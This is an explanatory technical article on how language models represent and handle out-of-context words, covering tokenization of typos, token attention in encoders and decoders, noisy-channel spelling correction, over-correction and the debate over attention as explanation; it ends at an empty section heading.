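# Robustness of language models to out-of-context words: when reliance on context becomes a liability, and how to test for it

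## How a language model represents a word it did not expect

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to assign probabilities to the words that could come next or fill a gap. It represents each word of the input as a vector, a list of numbers that depends partly on the word form (the letters as typed) and partly on the surrounding text. These two sources usually agree, but they conflict when a word is out of context, meaning that the model gives it a low probability at its place in the text, whether or not it is an error. A robust model correctly handles both typos and unexpected words that the writer intended. For a typo, the surrounding text is the better guide to what the writer meant, but a model that relies on it will misread an unexpected word that the writer intended.

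### Tokens and typos

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, each a whole word, a piece of a word or a single character from a fixed list. The list for Google's BERT model has 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, *BERT*, 2018). Byte-pair encoding, the most widely used method of building such a list, keeps frequent words whole and splits rare ones (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, *From Tokens to Words*, 2024). The pieces need not mean anything. According to *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024), the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 2 cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and it cuts "Hawaii" into two pieces but "hawaii" into four.

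A language model learns a vector, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary, and its computation starts from these embeddings. A typo can therefore change much more of the input than one letter. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which splits into "you" and "neg". With the typo, the model starts from the embeddings of a pronoun and a fragment instead of the embedding of "young". Because some of the trouble might come from the split rather than the wrong letter, Tsuji and colleagues also ran a control in which the word was spelled correctly but split unusually, into "y" and "oung".

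A misspelling tends to do more damage when fewer of the word's original tokens survive. Li, Liu and Gao (2023), in *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, sorted misspellings this way. "Hilariousss" keeps all the tokens of "hilarious" and adds two. "Efeectiveness" keeps "iveness" but loses "effect". "Tasty" is a single token, and "taaasty" becomes "ta", "aa" and "sty", which keeps none of the original. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and misspelled words, where 1 means that the two vectors point the same way. For BERT, the average was 0.69 when every original token survived, 0.58 when some did, and 0.29 when a single-token word was broken up. The clean words had a similarity of 0.69 to the unrelated word "the", so by this measure words like "taaasty" ended up further from their originals than "the"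 was. The test was harsh, because the model saw each word without a sentence and had no context to repair it from. But it does show that familiar words are vulnerable to misspelling, because they are the ones stored as single tokens.

### How attention mixes a word with its surroundings

BERT and today's chat systems both use the transformer, a network design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer is a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention moves information between positions in the text, and then a small feed-forward network processes each position separately. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) illustrates attention with the sentence "Harvey played with Jonny on the swings before he went home". To work out who "he" is, the model should give "Harvey" a large attention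 weight at the position of "he".

The computation runs as follows. From its current vector, each position $i$ produces three new vectors: a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The model multiplies the query of position $i$ with the key of every position $j$ (a dot product, which is large when the two vectors match) and divides by the square root of their length $d_k$. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output for position $i$ is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight:

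$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

One of those weights, $a_{ii}$, is the share that a position gives to its own token. In the phrase "a young swan", for example, the position of "young" might have scores of 0 for "a", 2 for itself and 1 for "swan" (invented numbers). Softmax turns these into weights of about 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so about two thirds of the attention output at that position comes from "young" itself.

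A transformer carries out this computation several times in parallel in every layer, with separately learned queries, keys and values. Each parallel copy is a head; the original transformer had eight per layer. Token attention is the weight $a_{ii}$ averaged over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$\text{token attention}_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{ii}^{(h)}$$

Two features of the design make this number hard to interpret. Vaswani and colleagues built a residual connection around each attention step, which adds the position's existing vector to the output of attention. A position with a token attention of zero would still carry its own word forward. Also, from the second layer on, a position's vector already contains information from other positions as well as from its own word.

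### Encoders and decoders

BERT is an encoder, so every position can attend to the text on both sides. Chat systems are decoders, in which a position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Designers enforce this by setting the attention scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Decoders need this restriction because they generate text from left to right, before the later words exist.

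In a decoder, the position of "young" in "a young swan" cannot attend to "swan". With the scores from the example above, the remaining weights become 0.12 for "a" and 0.88 for "young". The token attention of "young" therefore rises from 0.67 to 0.88, although the word itself has not changed. The first token of any text has a token attention of exactly 1, so raw values from the two types of model are not comparable.

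The difference also affects where a model can repair a damaged word. When a decoder processes "a youneg swan", it can use only the text so far at the positions of "you" and "neg". From "swan" onwards, it can attend to both the damaged word and "swan", so it may settle on a reading of the damaged word at a later position.

Likelihood, the probability that a model gives to a token at its position, differs in the same way. For a decoder, it is the probability of the token $x_i$ given everything before it, $P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$. For an encoder, it is usually measured by replacing the token with a blank and asking for its probability given the text on both sides, $P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}, x_{i+1}, \ldots, x_n)$. In "On the plate lay a newspaper folded around fish and chips", a decoder predicts "newspaper" from "On the plate lay a" alone, while an encoder also uses "folded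 around fish and chips", so the word can be out of context for the decoder but ordinary for the encoder.

When a word consists of several tokens, a decoder's probability for the whole word is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the later tokens are often easy to guess from the earlier ones. After "Hawai", the token "i" is close to certain, even in a sentence where Hawaii is unexpected, so the last token's probability alone does not show that the word was unexpected. This matters because *Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers* (2023) reports a correlation between likelihood and token attention.

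Until recently, published encoders and decoders differed in their data and training as well as in the direction they read, so it was hard to tell how much the direction mattered. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) describes five pairs of models, from 17 million to 1 billion parameters, in which the encoder and decoder share the same data, architecture and training recipe. A 400-million-parameter encoder beat a 1-billion-parameter decoder at judging whether one sentence follows from another, even after the decoder had received additional encoder-style training. Decoders had the advantage at generating text. So a result about unexpected words in BERT, which is an encoder, is only a hypothesis about chat systems until someone repeats it on a decoder.

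### Why training rewards the use of context

To train BERT, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in each training text and had the model predict the original token at those positions. In 80% of the selected cases they replaced the token with a blank, so the model could use only the context. In 10% they left the token unchanged, to bias the representation towards the word actually present. In the last 10% they substituted a random token. In their example, "my dog is hairy" becomes "my dog is apple", and the model must still predict "hairy" at the fourth word.

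That last rule is of special interest here, since it presents an ordinary word in a surprising place and rewards the model for overruling it. A little arithmetic shows how strong the incentive is. Suppose that the random token is equally likely to be any of the 30,000 on the list, and let $p$ be the probability of the visible word given its context. Since unchanged and random tokens are equally common, the chance that the visible word is the original is

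$$\frac{p}{p + 1/30{,}000}$$

If a word has a likelihood of one in a thousand, the probability that it is the original word is 97%, so an ideal predictor would keep it. That probability falls to 50% at a likelihood of one in 30,000 and to 3% at one in a million, where the best guess is that the word does not belong. This guess was usually right in BERT's training data, but it is wrong when a person meant to write the unlikely word.

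It is less clear how much this rule matters in practice. Devlin and colleagues also trained a version without random tokens, which scored 84.4% instead of 84.2% on a benchmark of inference between sentences, and 95.2 instead of 95.4 on finding names in text. These differences are small, but neither benchmark concentrates on surprising words, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the rule affects a model's handling of such words.

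Decoders learn by predicting the next token at every position, with a loss of $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave the actual token. This training doesn't insert random words, but ordinary text contains typos, and what follows a misspelled word is mostly what would have followed the correct spelling. A model that represents "youneg" much as it represents "young" will therefore predict the continuation better. The same objective also somewhat discourages the model from replacing an unusual word the writer intended with a more expected one, because later text often refers back to the unusual word, and the model would predict those tokens badly.

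That protection depends on the word having appeared often enough in training. A rare word usually has no embedding of its own, so the model has to build a representation of it from pieces whose embeddings come largely from other words. Researchers call this process detokenization. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced it in twelve models, all working on English. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces of a word to its last piece, and the feed-forward network combines that signal with the last piece's own vector. In Llama 2 most of this happens in the first few layers.

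Language models do not always combine the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole, even for common words. Busigin and Pinter cut single-token words in two and compared the late-layer vector with that of the intact word. The similarity was 0.91 for "po" plus "or" and "poor", but only 0.48 for "err" plus "or" and "error". When they split "advanced" into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. In a larger test, Kaplan and colleagues artificially split correctly spelled words and found that the vector at the last piece matched the original word in more than 80% of cases at the best layer of Llama 2. For typos, the figure was about 40%.

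Words that the tokenizer normally splits are harder to study, because there is no whole-word vector to compare them with. Kaplan and colleagues took the vector at the last piece of each such word, placed it in a prompt that asked for the word to be repeated, and checked whether Llama 2 could spell it out. It failed for 22.6% of the words, whichever layer the vector came from. The model may still represent some of those words in a form that the prompt did not reveal. Busigin and Pinter tested only words that have their own token, and they leave open whether their account covers rare words, technical terms and proper names.

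### Kinds of out-of-context word

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, found no agreed definition even of a misspelling. The categories they collected overlap. Some are based on what happened to the letters (two swapped, as in "ncie" for "nice", or one replaced, as in "nite"), others on whether the error arose naturally or came from a program, and others on intent. Someone who writes "wooooow" does so deliberately, and correcting it to "wow" would lose the emphasis. For testing a model, it is more useful to classify cases by the input the network receives and what the writer meant.

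| Kind | Example | What the model receives | Intended word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | "a youneg swan" | usually unfamiliar pieces | a different one: "young" |
| Real-word error | "a letter form the bank" | a familiar token | a different one: "from" |
| Rare term | "the futtock had rotted" (a curved timber in a ship's frame) | usually pieces, seldom seen together | the one written |
| New or invented word | "he fitted a trelvin under the sink" | pieces never seen together as a word | the one written |
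| Ordinary word in a surprising place | "the goat ate the contract" | a familiar token | the one written |

It is hard to tell from the tokens alone whether a writer mistyped a word or invented one, or whether an ordinary word in a surprising place is a mistake. The answer depends on which word the writer intended, so a tester needs a rule for weighing letters against context before measuring anything.

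The context suggests sugar in both "She stirred a spoonful of suger into her tea" and "She stirred a spoonful of butter into her tea". Relying on that context helps a model interpret the first sentence correctly, because "suger" is a typo. In the second, it can lead the model to describe the tea as sweet, which would be a mistake if the writer was describing breakfast in Tibet, where people do put butter in their tea.

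## Deciding whether a word should be corrected, kept or queried

To score how a model handles unusual words, the tester must first decide whether the model should correct each word, keep it as written, or ask the writer which word they meant. According to *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction* (Wilcox-O'Hearn, 2014), language-processing programs generally treat an unknown word as a valid new one, while interactive spellcheckers leave the decision to the user.

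### Reasons to keep, correct or ask

Keeping most rare words is the right default. Someone who writes "okapi", for example, almost certainly means the animal. Designers of early spellcheckers debated whether to leave rare words out of their dictionaries, because a program that accepts "tort" will miss the error in "the teacher tort us". Mitton, in *Spellcheckers*, cites a 1989 study by Damerau and Mays that concluded against leaving them out, because a rare word in a text is more likely to be correct than to be a mistake.

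A word's absence from a dictionary is also weak evidence of an error. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports that a 100,000-word dictionary contained only 73% of the distinct words in one collection of web queries, and that the missing words included "multiplayer" and "mallorca". Whether a spelling looks unusual can also depend on the reader, since "labour" is standard in Britain and "labor" in America. Sperduti and Moreo point out that correcting a character's dialect can destroy something that a literary translator needs to preserve.

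The case for correction is stronger when a rare word closely resembles a common one. A "calender" is a machine for smoothing cloth or paper, but Mitton notes that all fourteen occurrences of the word in the British National Corpus, a large collection of British texts, are misspellings of "calendar". In several studies of handwriting, a quarter to a third of all misspellings produced another real word.

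Querying a word makes sense when the text does not show which word was intended. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Spelling Correction*, describe a dataset sentence in which a waiter says "bite 30 yuan". The answer key replaces "bite" with a similar character meaning "need", but "charge" would also fit, so a model that chooses "charge" loses marks for an equally good correction. For such an item, a tester should accept either correction or a question about which word was meant.

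Unnecessary queries, however, can make a tool effectively unusable, as Mitton observes of spellcheckers that constantly raise false alarms. A query also has to include the right word among its options. Given "I've cort a cold", the word processor WordPerfect 5.1 offered 69 suggestions, including "karate" and "scurried" but not "caught".

### The noisy-channel rule

A rule from spelling correction combines the evidence of the letters with the evidence of the context. It treats the written word as a message that has passed through a noisy channel, in this case a person typing, who may have altered it on the way. If $x$ is the word on the page, $w$ a word the writer might have meant, and $c$ the context, then

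$$P(w \mid x, c) \propto P(w \mid c)\, P(x \mid w)$$

The first factor is the probability of the intended word $w$ in that context. The second is the probability that someone who meant $w$ would write $x$. The rule follows from Bayes' theorem, assuming that the chance of a particular slip depends on the intended word and not on the rest of the sentence.

Jurafsky and Martin trace the noisy channel to Claude Shannon's 1948 work, and the combination of the two probabilities to a 1967 paper by Raviv at IBM on machine reading of printed characters. Groups at AT&T and IBM then applied it to spelling at about the same time. AT&T's *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (Kernighan, Church and Gale, 1990) dealt with typos that are not words, while IBM's *Context based spelling correction* (Damerau, Mercer and Mays, 1991) dealt with mistakes that produce other correct words.

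The AT&T group's best-known example is the typo "acress". By Jurafsky and Martin's figures, someone typing "actress" is about 13 times as likely to produce it as someone typing "across", because typists drop a "t" after a "c" far more often than they type "e" for "o". But "across" is about 13 times as common a word, so it comes out very slightly ahead. The original sentence concerned a "stellar and versatile acress whose" sass and glamour defined her. Once the calculation includes the neighbouring words, "actress" is much more probable.

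The same rule can justify leaving a surprising word alone. Suppose a clinical note says "hydralazine", a drug for high blood pressure, where the context leads the reader to expect "hydroxyzine", an antihistamine. All the numbers here are invented. Someone who means hydralazine writes "hydralazine" with probability 0.99, and someone who means hydroxyzine writes it by mistake with probability 0.001. If the context gives hydralazine a probability of 2% and hydroxyzine the remaining 98%, the odds that the writer meant hydralazine are

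$$\frac{0.02 \times 0.99}{0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 20$$

or about 20 to 1, so the model should keep the word even though the context favoured the other drug by 49 to 1. If the context gives hydralazine only 0.01%, the same calculation gives about 0.1, or 1 to 10, and the rule corrects the word. The balance tips at a context probability of roughly 0.1%.

Whether to correct a word also depends on how careful the writer is. Jurafsky and Martin consider the phrase "two of thew", in which "thew" could be a typo for "the" or a rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people mistype one word in 20, which makes "the" about 35 times as likely as "thew". If the chance of each particular typo falls in proportion to the overall error rate, then by their figures "thew" becomes more likely once the writer mistypes fewer than about one word in 670. Published estimates of spelling errors range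 from 1–2% when people carefully retype printed text to 10–15% in web queries, so it might be best to correct a string in a search box but keep the same string in a proofread book.

### When context becomes a liability

In the drug example, the letters favoured hydralazine by 990 to 1. Context becomes a liability when it counts for more than the evidence warrants. Jurafsky and Martin describe a variant of the rule that raises the context probability to a power $\lambda$, which designers adjust to suit the task. At $\lambda = 1$ the rule is unchanged. At $\lambda = 2$, the context odds of 49 to 1 against hydralazine become 2,401 to 1, and the combined odds in the 2% case change from 20 to 1 for hydralazine to about 2.4 to 1 against it. A neural language model has no explicit $\lambda$, but it can behave as if $\lambda$ were set too high.

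A model can also weigh the evidence properly and still go wrong because its context probabilities are wrong. If hydralazine really appears in 2% of such notes and the model puts it at 0.01%, the model will change a word that it should have kept. So a tester should not take the context probabilities for the answer key from the model under test. Better sources are counts from similar documents, or judgements from people who know the subject and can see the surrounding text. *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (Church and Gale, 1991) reports that human judges were very reluctant to choose a correction without context, and much more comfortable with a line or two of it.

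Training may teach a model the wrong channel, meaning the wrong expectations about how errors arise. The letters of the random tokens in BERT's training gave no clue to the words they replaced, whereas human slips often resemble the intended word. Brill and Moore note that a person who means "the" is fairly likely to write "teh" and extremely unlikely to write "hippopotamus". By this reasoning, a model should correct "a spoonful of suger", which is one letter away from "sugar", and keep "a spoonful of butter", because hardly anyone types "butter" when they mean "sugar". People do sometimes write one word while thinking of another, but the context would have to be overwhelming to justify a correction.

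The decision should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. If a wrong correction does 20 times as much harm as a missed error, the model should correct only when the odds of an error are better than 20 to 1. In the 0.01% case the odds are 10 to 1, so it should keep "hydralazine" even though the writer probably meant something else. Jurafsky and Martin describe practical spellcheckers with a similar margin, which replace a word only when the correction's log probability exceeds the original's by a set threshold.

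With drug names, wrongly keeping a word and wrongly correcting it are both serious mistakes, because either way the patient gets the wrong drug. The table below shows the average harm from keeping and from correcting the word, counting a wrong drug as 100 arbitrary units of harm. The numbers are again invented.

| Context probability of hydralazine | Odds that the writer meant it | Cost of keeping | Cost of correcting |
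|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 to 1 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.1% | about even | 50 | 50 |
| 0.01% | 1 to 10 | 91 | 9 |

If a question to the prescriber carries a penalty of 10 units, asking is worthwhile only in the middle row, but if the penalty is 1 unit, it is worthwhile in all three, including the two where the noisy-channel rule gives a fairly confident answer. The right response to a word in a medical test may therefore be to ask about it, although a test that offers only multiple-choice answers cannot give credit for asking.

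### Over-correction in practice

Over-correction means replacing a correct but unusual word with a more expected one. Spelling programs did this long before neural networks. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the basic noisy-channel method, applied to each word in turn, tends to replace rare words and names with more frequent ones. Wilcox-O'Hearn tested a version that judged each word by the two before it, on Wikipedia text in which about one word in 200 had a chance of being altered. The program was nearly always right when it only had to choose between the original word and one random variation, but when any word might be wrong, it could not reliably find the real errors without introducing many more.

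Much of the difficulty in deciding whether to correct a word comes from the rarity of errors, and a better model doesn't remove it. In a made-up example where 50 of 10,000 words are wrong, a model that repairs 90% of the errors but changes 1% of the correct words would fix 45 words and spoil about 100.

Large language models over-correct too. Liu and colleagues give the example of an error-free Chinese sentence about a server's first day at work, in which the model replaced the word for "server" with a more common synonym, roughly "waiter". They attribute such changes to how these models are trained, and report that proper nouns, punctuation and date formats are also affected. This change did little harm because the two words mean the same thing, but a replaced proper noun may refer to someone else.

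Another of their examples looks similar but involves a different mistake. The input described a party for "the leader's son", using a word that Liu and colleagues translate as "graduation party", but one character had been mistyped as another with the same pronunciation. The model left the wrong character alone and changed the correct one next to it, which turned the occasion into a birthday party. The word did need correcting, but the model made the wrong correction. The result suggests that the model favoured a familiar phrase, but a tester who counts it as over-correction will overstate how often the model changes text that needed no correction. Liu and colleagues illustrate these failures with models such as GPT-4 and Llama, but their examples do not establish how often either failure occurs.

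Over-correction may also explain some errors in letter-editing tasks. In *Enhancing LLM Character-Level Manipulation via Divide and Conquer*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked models to delete, insert or substitute letters in common English words. A model returned "include" when the right answer was "iclude", and "movies" when it was "moviesq", which Xiong and colleagues call auto-correction. But each output is also the word the model was given, so it may simply have failed to make the edit. To separate the two explanations, a tester could start from a misspelling and ask for an edit that produces a different misspelling. A model that corrects would return a real word, and a model that fails to edit would return the original misspelling. The models in the study were also fairly old and mostly small: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

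For *The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms*, Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues (2026) collected the first words people thought of when they saw a cue word. They asked language models to clean up the German responses that neither a spellchecker nor a search of Wikipedia titles had recognised, changing as little as possible. The models were to keep correctly spelled names and correctly spelled words in any language, and to correct a misspelling if the cue and the participant's other answers made the intended word clear. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b agreed with human corrections in 66% of cases, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout in 45%.

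A disagreement in those figures could mean that the model changed a correct word, missed a misspelling or picked the wrong replacement, so the figures don't measure over-correction alone. They also cover only the responses that simpler methods had failed to resolve. Still, even with explicit instructions about when to keep a word, neither model came close to human judgement on these hard cases. The participants were anonymous, so Aeschbach and colleagues could not ask them what they had meant. Instead, they published the raw responses and the stage at which each correction was made, so that other researchers can undo the changes.

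### Substitution errors

Over-correction is easy to see when a model rewrites a text, because the tester can compare the two versions. Most uses of language models involve answering a question or summarising a document, and there a misreading may leave no trace of the original word. A substitution error is an answer that would be right for the expected word but is wrong for the word that was written. For example, if a note correctly prescribes hydralazine and the model explains that the patient is taking an antihistamine, it has made a substitution error, even if it spells "hydralazine" correctly.

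To detect a substitution error, the tester needs a question whose answer differs between the two words. "What is this drug for?" works for hydralazine and hydroxyzine, but "Can the patient take this drug by mouth?" doesn't, because the answer is yes for both. The first question also distinguishes substitution from ignorance. If a model calls hydralazine an antibiotic, it is wrong, but its answer doesn't fit hydroxyzine, the expected drug, either. A single answer that fits the expected drug could still be a guess, so the tester should ask about several properties on which the two drugs differ.

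The same response can count as a success or a failure, depending on the answer key. If the prescriber meant hydroxyzine and mistyped it, "an antihistamine" is correct. A tester who writes the items knows which word was intended, but with text collected from real users, the tester has to infer it. If the intended word is too uncertain to support a single answer, the tester should leave the item out or count a request for clarification as correct.

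## Measuring attention to an unexpected word

A model's answers can show that it misread a word, but not how this happened. Token attention, the share of attention that a position gives to its own token, looks like a way to find out, because a model that overrules a word might attend to it less. The claim that models do this comes from a short paper by Ruscio, Maiorca and Silvestri, *Attention-likelihood relationship in transformers*, published in 2023 in the Tiny Papers track of ICLR, a machine-learning conference.

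### The 2023 experiment

Ruscio and colleagues took 20,285 sentences from WordNet, a database of English words and their meanings, and ran them through five encoders. These included BERT and RoBERTa, a model from Facebook that follows BERT's design. The procedure had four steps:

1. Run the clean sentence and record the attention weights in every layer.
2. Replace one token with another that the model considers unlikely there, and run the sentence again.
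3. Average the weights over the heads of each layer. This gives a square table with a row and a column for every position, and token attention is on its diagonal.
4. Correlate token attention with likelihood, separately for the clean and the changed sentences.

The results for the last layer of RoBERTa base, the smaller version of that model, were:

| | Clean sentences | Changed sentences |
|---|---|---|
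| Mean token attention | 0.124 | 0.043 |
| Correlation with likelihood | 0.247 | 0.802 |

Token attention fell by about two thirds, and its correlation with likelihood became strong. The fall comes from a simple before-and-after comparison, but the correlation is harder to interpret because of how Ruscio and colleagues measured likelihood.

They left the token visible instead of replacing it with a blank. Given "the goat ate the contract", an encoder may therefore assign "contract" a high probability simply by copying it. This likelihood depends partly on how much information about the written word reaches the last layer, and token attention helps preserve that information. So the correlation might arise because unlikely words attract less attention, or because words that receive less attention are harder to copy.

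The correlation may also have risen partly because likelihood varies more in the changed sentences. If the model can copy nearly every word in the clean sentences, their likelihoods will all be close to 1, and a quantity that hardly varies cannot correlate strongly with anything. If the underlying relationship is a straight line with the same slope and scatter in both sets of sentences, a roughly fivefold increase in the spread of likelihoods would be enough to raise the correlation from 0.247 to 0.802.

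Lai, Lalwani and Zhang (2020), in *Context Analysis for Pre-trained Masked Language Models*, separated the two sources of information by hiding the word whose probability they measured. They then hid context words, starting with those that mattered least, until the target's probability had dropped by nearly a fifth. BERT used about 75% of the sentence, compared with about 30% for a bidirectional LSTM, an older type of network, that they had trained on the same text. This shows how much context BERT can use to predict a hidden word, but not how it weighs context against a word that is in its input. A better version of the 2023 experiment would measure likelihood with the word blanked out and token attention with the word in place.

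### Where the lost attention goes

Attention weights add up to 1, so whatever a position takes away from its own token must go to other positions. Take "The goat ate the grass on Monday." With the full stop and the special tokens that an encoder adds at the start and end, it has ten tokens, assuming that each word is a single token. Now replace "grass" with "contract", and suppose that token attention at that position falls by the average amount for RoBERTa base. For simplicity, suppose also that the other nine tokens had equal shares to begin with. The lost 0.081 could spread evenly over them, or it could all go to the full stop:

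| Attention from the changed position to | Clean | Changed, loss spread evenly | Changed, loss goes to the full stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own token | 0.124 | 0.043 | 0.043 |
| the full stop | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.178 |
| each of the other eight tokens | 0.097 | 0.106 | 0.097 |

Token attention is the same in both scenarios, but the model attends more to "goat" and "ate" only in the first. The second could realistically happen. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) describes a pattern in BERT in which many positions attend to the same token, often a special token or a punctuation mark. Attention that moves to a full stop is unlikely to give the model much information about what goats eat, so a fall in token attention doesn't necessarily mean that the model is using context more.

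Ruscio and colleagues examined this with a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks the values from two groups together and checks whether one group's values tend to be higher. They obtained a p-value of about 0.5, so a difference at least as large as the one observed would arise by chance about half the time if the groups did not differ. Failing to find a difference is not evidence that the lost attention spreads evenly. The test is also poorly suited to the question. If all the lost attention goes to the full stop, eight of the nine context tokens keep the same share, and a test based on ranks could easily miss the change in the ninth.

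Reporting attention to special tokens, punctuation and ordinary words separately would be more informative. To show that attention is spread evenly, a researcher would have to decide in advance how large a departure from evenness matters, then show that the actual departure is smaller.

### Lower and upper layers

In BERT, whose twelve layers Ruscio and colleagues number from 0 to 11, replacing the word lowered token attention only in layers 0 and 1 and layers 9 to 11. In the other seven, layers 2 to 8, BERT gave the unexpected word more attention at its own position than it had given the original word. The paper's abstract says that the effect is strongest in the higher layers, but a reader could easily miss that the direction is reversed in most of BERT's layers.

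In the middle layers, little in the context may match an unexpected word, so more of the attention goes to the word itself, while the last layers may already be computing a prediction. Lai and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Voita and others that encoders of this kind tend to reconstruct a token's identity near the top. If a word looks like a random substitution, the best reconstruction may be a different word.

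The choice of layer can therefore decide a test's result. An average over all of BERT's layers would mix rises with falls and might show almost no change. The upper layers matter in practice. When Devlin and colleagues used BERT's vectors as fixed inputs to another program, they got their best results by joining the vectors from the last four layers. Token attention fell in three of those four.

### What an attention weight leaves out

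Averaging over heads can hide differences between them. BERT base has twelve heads in each layer, so a mean of 0.043 could come from twelve heads that each assign the word about 4% of their attention, or from one head that assigns it about half and eleven that assign it almost none. In the second case, that one head may specialise in preserving the written word.

A token's contribution also depends on its value vector, which the model multiplies by the attention weight. If the value vector of "contract" were 2.9 times as long as that of "grass", a weight of 0.043 on "contract" would contribute as much as a weight of 0.124 on "grass". *Order in the Court* (2021), a comparison of methods for explaining models, mentions two corrections for problems of this kind. One takes the length of the vectors into account, and the other removes the part of the weights that has no effect on the output.

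The larger omission is the residual connection, which carries a position's existing vector past the attention step. Zhai (2026), in *Exclusive Self Attention*, tested how much a decoder needs attention to the current word when it has this other route. From the attention output $y_i$ at each position $i$, Zhai removed everything that points in the direction of the position's own value vector, $v_i$:

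$$z_i = y_i - \frac{y_i \cdot v_i}{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}\, v_i$$

Attention in the modified network can't pass on the word's own value vector, however high its token attention. Yet the modified models predicted text better than standard ones at all three sizes Zhai trained, from 0.7 to 2.7 billion parameters. Their average score on eight benchmarks was 0.3 points higher at the smallest size and 1.4 points higher at the largest. Zhai attributes the improvement to the residual connection, which already delivers the word to the feed-forward network and so leaves attention free to gather context.

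These models were trained without that component from the start, so they could adapt to its absence during training. RoBERTa might still depend on its token attention. But the result undermines the assumption that a word with low token attention has been lost. In Zhai's models, a high value is even less informative, because a head with no useful information to retrieve can place its attention on its own position, where most of that attention has no effect.

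### Whether training with random words causes the effect

BERT's training could explain why an encoder might attend less to unlikely words, since it rewarded the model for predicting a different word when the one in the text looked like a random substitution. Devlin and colleagues point out that the input doesn't show which tokens the model will have to predict or which are random, so the model must treat any word as possibly wrong. According to *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models* (2020), RoBERTa's training used the same mix of masked, unchanged and random tokens. The drop in token attention could therefore be a result of how these two models were trained rather than a general property of transformers.

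Nobody seems to have tested this, but the versions of BERT that Devlin and colleagues trained with different proportions suggest an experiment. The table compares three recipes that each blank 80% of the tokens selected for prediction. In the MNLI benchmark, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

| Rest of the selected tokens | A visible word is the right answer | MNLI accuracy | Best policy at a visible word |
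|---|---|---|---|
| 20% unchanged | always | 84.4% | always copy it |
| 10% unchanged, 10% random | half the time | 84.2% | copy it if it fits the context |
| 20% random | almost never | 84.1% | always predict another word |

Only the standard recipe, the middle one, rewards a model for treating likely and unlikely words differently. If the training exercise explains the 2023 result, the gap in token attention between clean and changed sentences should shrink under both of the other recipes. If the gap stays the same, the explanation is wrong. The three models are so close in accuracy that a difference in the gap probably wouldn't come from one of them being a worse model.

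The more recent *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?* (2022) recommends replacing every selected token with a blank, never with a random word. When 40% of tokens were selected, adding random or unchanged tokens made the encoders worse on most tasks. An encoder trained with blanks only never has to predict a word it can see, so the figures for BERT and RoBERTa may not apply to it.

### The dispute over attention as an explanation

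Before the 2023 experiment, Jain and Wallace (2019) had already argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights largely do not explain what a model does. Across a range of language tasks, the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures, which estimate how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. They also found very different sets of weights that led to the same prediction. If a film review gets the same verdict whether the model attends to "brilliant" or to "and", its attention to "brilliant" can hardly be the reason for the verdict.

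Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence on correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, and had detached them from the part of the network that normally computes them. The film reviews averaged 179 tokens and the output was a single number, so it isn't surprising that many combinations of weights give the same result. Their existence doesn't show that any trained model would use them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

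"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed tests that take the rest of the model into account. The simplest was to fix all the attention weights at equal values and retrain the model. For sorting news stories by topic, the F1 score (which runs from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention could not have explained much there. For detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

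In another test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave a trained model's attention weights to a much simpler network that processed each word without its neighbours. If the weights mark important words, they should help the simple network too. On the diabetes notes, it scored 0.753 with the trained model's weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself, and 0.503 with alternative weights from a model trained to attend differently. In a similar task on anaemia, however, the alternative weights did as well as the originals, at 0.932 against 0.931. The results therefore support a narrower conclusion, that attention is informative for only some tasks.

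All of Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments used LSTM classifiers with a single attention layer just before the output. In a transformer, many more layers, heads and residual connections separate an attention weight from the output, so applying their partial defence of attention to RoBERTa would require new evidence.

*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test by Serrano and Smith, who removed words in order of supposed importance and noted how soon the model's decision changed. Attention weights combined with their gradients ranked the words better than the weights alone. To check whether an unexpected word influenced an answer, a tester could start with that combination, or skip attention and measure the effect of removing the word.

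### From attention to robustness

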